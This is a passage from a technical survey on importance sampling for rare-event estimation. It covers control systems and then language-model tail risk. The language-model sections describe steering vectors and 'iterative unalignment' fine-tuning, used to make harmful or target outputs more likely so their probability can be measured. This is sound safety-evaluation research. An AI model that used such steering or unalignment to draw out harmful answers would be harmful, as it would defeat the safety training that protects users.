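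The region in step 3 has an explicit formula, so an optimisation program can search all of it without relying on random samples to reach every part. Apart from sampling error, the result is an upper bound provided that strengthening a disturbance never turns a failure into a safe run. This condition holds when all pushes act in the same direction, but not when one push can cancel another. Arief and colleagues describe their car-following problem only as close to meeting it.

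### Mixing in other distributions

The defensive mixture needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region. It limits every weight to 1/α, where α is the share of nominal runs. The average squared weight, with non-failures counted as zero, is therefore at most μ/α, where μ is the failure probability, and the tester needs at most 1/α times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same variance. The mixture's density is also at least 1 − α times that of the learned proposal, so adding nominal runs makes a good proposal only slightly less efficient. With α = 0.1, the mixture needs ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo in the worst case, but usually only about 11% more than the learned proposal would need alone.

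But as with the two-sided robot, the mixture rarely corrects the estimate. If a tenth of the 50,000 runs on Corso and colleagues' pendulum were nominal, those nominal runs would include a fall in a missed direction in only about one experiment in 20. In that experiment, the single fall would make the estimate about ten times too high.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, mix a heavy-tailed distribution into the proposal during learning to find failures that the proposal alone might miss. The heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme disturbances more often than a Gaussian would. It supplies every sample in the first round, and its share shrinks to practically zero by the last. Their method also starts with 20 components and removes those that contribute little, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of failure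 regions.

They compared it with an earlier version that has neither change, repeating each estimate 50 times. One problem had the same form as the two-sided robot, but with only two inputs and a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The new method's average estimate was within 0.01% of the true value, partly by luck, since individual estimates varied by about 5%. The earlier version was 23% off.

On a problem with three failure regions, the earlier version's estimates were 24% off on average and varied by 7%. The new method's estimates were only 8% off but varied more, by 15%.

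Gao and Karniadakis offer these tests as evidence but don't prove a guarantee. The heavy-tailed part is gone by the last round, so it doesn't limit the weights in the final estimate. They report that the heavy-tailed part helps little in high dimensions, and they tried at most 20 inputs.

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, tested another fix on an easier version of the three-region problem. They fit several Gaussians at once, using multiple importance sampling. If the effective sample size drops below half the number of samples, they also even out the weights during learning by raising them to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Innes and Ramamoorthy did this too, but with a power that evened out the weights much more.

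With only two Gaussians for the three regions, quadrupling the number of samples lowered the typical error from 28% to 21%. With four Gaussians, it lowered the error from 16% to 4%. Extra samples reduce the error much more when there are enough Gaussians to cover every region.

### Fitting fewer directions

Adding mixture components doesn't help if each one has too many parameters to fit. A Gaussian over 200 disturbances has 20,100 variances and covariances, so a mixture of eight has about 160,000. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives each Gaussian separate variances along only eight learned directions and the same variance in all the others. This leaves about 13,000 parameters. The method fits these to 2,000 weighted elite runs per round.

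They tested both kinds of mixture on a function with four failure regions, an oscillator with two, and an F-16 that can either hit the ground or stall. The table gives the average error and its standard deviation over 50 repetitions. The last column gives the error expected from plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs as the low-rank method.

| Problem | Inputs | Full covariance | Low-rank | Plain Monte Carlo |
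|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 40 | −99.7% ± 0.6 | −2% ± 2 | ± 19% |
| Four regions | 60 | −99.9% ± 0.2 | 0% ± 3 | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | −99.9% ± 0.0 | −1% ± 2 | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | −99.9% ± 0.0 | 0% ± 3 | ± 19% |
| F-16 | 202 | −99.9% ± 0.0 | −49% ± 62 | ± 15% |

On the first four problems, the full-covariance estimates are useless and the low-rank ones are far better than plain Monte Carlo. On the F-16, plain Monte Carlo would have given better estimates than either. The full-covariance mixture found only stalls, while the low-rank mixture found both stalls and ground collisions. The full-covariance mixture still had the higher coverage score, 0.65 against 0.52. Kruse and colleagues computed that score from the disturbances and noticed the missing ground collisions only when they looked at the flights.

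*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2026) helps to explain why full covariance matrices are so hard to learn. It analyses a single round, in which the tester uses n weighted samples to estimate the covariance of d Gaussian inputs among the runs that reach the current threshold. Let L be the largest of the n weights, which are scaled to have an expected value of 1. The paper proves that the estimate is accurate if n/d is much larger than L, and inaccurate if n/d is much smaller. Because L usually grows with n, n has to grow faster than in proportion to d, which would be enough if all the weights were about equal.

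How much faster n must grow depends on λ, the proposal's smallest variance in any direction, where the nominal variance is 1. Growth faster than d^(1/λ), where d is the number of inputs, is always enough and in some cases necessary. This bound is d^2 when λ is 1/2 and d^5 when λ is 1/5.

If a robot falls when its pushes add up to at least five standard deviations, the sums that make it fall have only about 3% of the nominal variance. The Gaussian closest to the failure distribution is therefore very narrow in that direction, and using it as the proposal gives a poor estimate of the next round's covariance matrix. The low-rank mixtures may partly avoid this problem because they use a single average variance for their remaining directions, which stays close to the nominal value.

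Beh and colleagues tested this kind of failure with 100 inputs and 10,000 learning samples per round. With a full covariance matrix, the method either failed to converge or gave estimates that were nearly 100% off. It did well when they kept the nominal variance in every direction except that of the elite runs' mean. Adjusting the variance in the direction in which the elite runs varied least gave very poor results. With 334 inputs and a curved failure boundary, adjusting it in the direction of the mean was unreliable too. They put the limit for the standard method at about ten inputs.

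The proof assumes that the event's probability doesn't shrink towards zero as inputs are added, and that failure depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, no matter how many inputs there are. The second condition holds for the robot with 25 pushes, because failure depends only on their sum, but not for a robot that can fall at any of 1,000 steps, depending on the push at that step.

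## The same search applied to language models

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then sampling one. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

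### Tokens as actions

The set-up for control tasks carries over directly. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the nominal policy is the model's own token probabilities. For a prompt x and a text y of L tokens, the importance weight is

w(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In a conversation, the user's replies play the part of the simulator's transitions, and they cancel as long as the tester leaves them alone.

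The set of actions is far larger than in the control tasks. Corso and colleagues' discrete pendulum had five possible torques at each of 20 steps. GPT-2 Small, an early, very small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A proposal has to change the probabilities of these tokens depending on everything written so far.

Many failures also lack a graded score. For example, an agent either deletes important data or doesn't. Most safe runs don't show how close they came to failing, so the cross-entropy method cannot rank them. The ideal score would be the probability of failure given the text so far, which is the quantity V(s) that the value-based method tries to learn. Yang and colleagues point out that computing V(s) exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and that before the first token it equals μ, the failure probability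 the tester wants to estimate. Training a second model to predict V(s) requires examples of failures, and only about one ordinary run in every 1/μ produces one.

### Searching over the questions

One way to avoid both problems is to change the model's questions and leave its text generation alone. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turns the names and numbers in nine school arithmetic problems into variables. In one problem, a juggler has a number of balls, some fraction of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. Under the nominal distribution, every value of a variable is equally likely. The model answers each question several times, and the run fails if the majority answer is wrong or the vote is tied.

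The failures were highly concentrated. For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures on the juggling problem had 2/7 as the second fraction, one of 31 possible values. In a typical wrong answer, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The proposal has a separate distribution for each variable, with fewer than 100 probabilities in total for the juggling problem. Over ten rounds, the method fits these probabilities to the failing runs, weighting each run by its importance weight. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the method doesn't need a moving threshold. Each round moves the proposal only a tenth of the way to the new fit, so about 35% of each variable's original distribution remains after ten rounds. A defensive mixture then draws 10% to 50% of the questions from the original distribution.

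The table shows how many times more questions uniform sampling needed than the method to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. These results are for the setting with the most answers per question and 10% ordinary questions.

| Model | Answers per question | Problems with failures | Failure probabilities | Smallest saving | Median saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 8 | 0.02% to 7.2% | 1.2 times | 6 times | 17 times |
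| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 5 | 0.02% to 1.9% | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 4 | 0.03% to 2.6% | none | 8 times | 156 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. Almost every failure in that case involved the same multiplication, 35 × 43, so a proposal that treats the variables as independent could fit the failures nearly perfectly. The median saving over all 17 cases is a little under fivefold.

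The estimates were accurate where the method worked, with standard errors mostly between 0.3% and 4%. Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and reported savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value at least 98 times. The reported savings are therefore somewhat optimistic, because a tester without a reference value can't choose settings this way.

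The savings usually grew with the number of answers per question. For Qwen on one problem, they were 3.7, 6.5 and 16.4 times with 4, 8 and 16 answers. Kim and colleagues explain that voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. The savings may also grow because their proposal gets closer to the best one. They treat a proposal proportional to f* · p as optimal, where f* is the chance that a question fails, but Uesato and colleagues showed that the best proposal uses √f* instead. With more votes, most questions fail either nearly always or almost never, which makes the two proposals almost the same.

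"Five nines" reliability (99.999%) means a failure probability of 0.001%, but none of the measured failure probabilities was below about 0.017%. In ten of the 27 combinations of model and problem, the model never failed at the larger numbers of votes. In those cases, the method has no elite samples and keeps sampling uniformly. So the method makes an estimate more precise when uniform sampling already finds some failures, but it doesn't help find the first failure.

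A few parameters are enough here because the search is over inputs. The failures depend mostly on one or two values, and each weight is a product of at most eight ratios, rather than one ratio per token. But if a model fails very rarely on every question, changing the mix of questions can't make failures common, so the tester has to alter the answers.

### Three settings for a whole model

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy criterion to alter answers, but fit only three numbers. They compute a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless examples. Adding this vector while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. The three numbers are the strength of the vector, the share of the original model's probabilities to mix in at each token, and the point at which the original model takes over.

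To choose the settings, they sample answers at random settings, keep the harmful ones, and pick from a grid the combination that makes those answers most probable, counting each answer in proportion to its importance weight. This is a single round of the estimation version of the cross-entropy method. Switching back to the original model also keeps the importance weights from becoming too extreme, because every token after the switch multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

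With 1,000 sampled answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving. The comparison excludes requests with no harmful ordinary answers, so it can't test probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. Some of the printed estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Such a low estimate could mean that the model is very safe on that request, or that the steered model missed the usual route to a harmful answer.

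### Adjusting the model itself

Yang and colleagues use a far larger family of proposals. Each proposal is a copy of the language model with adjusted internal parameters, so one adjustment changes the token probabilities in every context. They call the method *iterative unalignment*. It needs a search signal but no examples of failures. The signal is a quantity that rises as failures become more likely and that the tester can differentiate with respect to the parameters. It only guides the search, and a separate yes-or-no rule defines the failure.

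In most of their tests the "failure" is just the appearance of a chosen token v, and the signal is the average log-probability of that token over all positions:

S(y) = (1/L) · Σ ln q(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This has a useful value even for a text that doesn't contain v. A penalty holds the proposal close to the original model. At each position it takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal's token probabilities to the original ones, summed over the whole vocabulary:

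R(y) = Σₜ Σᵤ q(u | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · ln[ q(u | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p(u | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The training goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. Take a gradient step that increases the average of S(y) − λ·R(y).
3. Compute the effective sample size as a share of the number of texts. Raise λ if the share is below its target, and lower λ if it is above.
4. Repeat for 300 rounds, then draw new texts and estimate μ with ordinary importance weights.

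Until a tenth of the texts contain the target token, step 3 uses all texts and a target of 0.005. After that it uses only the failing texts and a target of 0.1. In the published settings, the share can never fall as low as the first target, because the effective sample size of 128 texts is at least 1 and the share is therefore at least 0.0078. The rule can then only lower λ, so the restraint in the early rounds comes from λ's starting value of 10. With the later target, the rule responds to uneven weights, but only among the failures that the proposal has produced.

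The penalty applies to every text, including safe ones. Yang and colleagues also tried applying it only to failing texts, which worked worse because the early rounds contained no failures and so had no penalty.

### Reaching the event by unnatural text

Forcing the target token into unnatural places raises the failure rate, but Yang and colleagues warn that it under-samples the sequences that usually lead to the event in the original model.

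Suppose a model uses the word "sorceress" in one story in 100,000. In nine out of ten of these stories, the word appears partway through a tale about magic, and in the tenth it is the first word. A proposal that puts the word first in half of all stories, and otherwise matches the model, has a failure rate of 50%. But 1,000 runs will almost always give an estimate of about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. The failing runs all have the same weight, so the effective sample size looks perfect.

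The penalty R discourages this. For a given failure rate, its average is smallest when failing texts and safe texts each keep their original proportions within their own group. In the example, the average penalty is 6.2 nats for the proposal that forces the word to the front and 5.1 nats for the best proposal with the same failure rate. This difference of 1.1 nats is small, so a search signal that strongly favours one route could still outweigh it. Yang and colleagues also say that the penalty can't recover a kind of failure that the signal neglects.

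### Results down to one in a billion

The tests covered 319 events, the rarest with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Of these, 246 were single tokens, 10 were combinations of three tokens, and 63 were texts that a simple profanity classifier scored above a threshold.

The reference values come from about a million ordinary texts. Each text contributes the sum of the probabilities that the model gave to the target token at each position, stopping if the token appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly μ. Every text adds information whether or not the token occurs, so the method works even for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is too rare to measure by counting occurrences. For the rarest tokens, the reference values have standard errors of about 1%.

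The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. It gives the number of texts needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of μ.

| Text length | Iterative unalignment, after training | Plain Monte Carlo | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
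| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

The saving in computing time stayed above 800-fold at each length when they tightened the requirement to a factor of about three. These estimates are still rough by the standards of the control experiments. With 128 texts per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest tokens were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

Other events gave smaller gains. The method cut computing time by a factor of 35 for three words in a fixed order, with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and by a factor of 11 for three words in any order, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. For a common sequence, with a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much computing time as plain Monte Carlo, almost all of it for training.

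### Where the cross-entropy baselines failed

Yang and colleagues tried several forms of the cross-entropy method. They ranked texts by the same signal S that guided their own method on single tokens, so the cross-entropy method had a graded score.

The weighted form drew 128 texts per round, took the top 15% as elite samples, and adjusted the model's parameters by one gradient step to make those texts more probable, counting each by its importance weight. After 300 rounds, they drew 64,000 new texts of ten tokens:

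| Target token | μ | Texts expected to contain it in ordinary operation | Texts containing it, weighted cross-entropy | Failure rate, iterative unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 64 | 62% |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 1 | 17% |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |

The cross-entropy proposal had hardly moved from the original model, probably because the fit can reinforce only texts that it has already sampled. If none of them contains the target token, the fit can favour openings that make the token slightly more likely, but it doesn't raise the token's probability directly. The gradient of S raises it directly at every position, whether or not the token has appeared. Weighted versions that adjusted only a steering vector, or a fixed set of bonuses for individual tokens, had the same problem. They never produced a token with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹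 in 45,056 and 98,304 training texts.

Dropping the importance weights caused the opposite failure. The proposal concentrated on the few elite texts it had seen, and the estimates were far too low.

The most successful form was the optimisation version, applied to steering vectors instead of texts. Each round draws 128 vectors from a Gaussian, generates one text with each, and moves the Gaussian's mean halfway to the unweighted average of the best 30%. At ten tokens, this needed substantially fewer texts than plain Monte Carlo at some accuracy levels. At 50 tokens, it needed no fewer on single tokens and more on the profanity events. Gradient training of the same kinds of vector did better on single tokens at that length, so the poor result there is at least partly due to the search, not only to the limited family of vectors.

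The cross-entropy method could do better than these baselines show. The weighted results in the table come from one training run per token, and the 19 or so elite texts in each round are very few for a model with so many adjustable parameters. Larger batches would give steadier fits, but even a million texts in the first round would probably not contain a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

### Other searches over text

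*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest. Yang and colleagues tested it on five tokens, with 1.38 times the computing time of their own method. Its probability estimate was within 3% for the most common token and 35% too low for the next, similar to the results of iterative unalignment. It never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁵.

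In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many texts in parallel from the original model, without a proposal distribution. At regular intervals, they copy the promising texts and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For toxic stories with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, their best version needed about half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo.

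The saving is small, but the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about seven times more common, and reused the same texts. Their estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Angell and colleagues' steering method gave estimates that were 58% too low, because its proposal concentrated on the more toxic stories and drew too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures.

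### Small models and checkable events

The largest model that Yang and colleagues tested, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion parameters, and their longest texts had 50 tokens. Measuring how much repeated estimates vary takes a lot of computation. The single-token tests alone took 25 million passes through the models, each on a batch of 128 texts. At ten tokens, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many texts as GPT-2 Small to reach the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that its larger vocabulary may be the reason.

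Yang and colleagues chose these events because the true probabilities can be checked. The shortcut used to check them also makes importance sampling unnecessary for single tokens, since a million ordinary texts give accurate probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. No such shortcut exists for an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes files. The search signal is also harder to write down for such an agent. Yang and colleagues suggest using a signal for the delete command alone, because the failure can't happen without it. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal on the word "connect" and used it for events that also required other words. The estimates were still usable, but their errors grew with each word that the signal left out.
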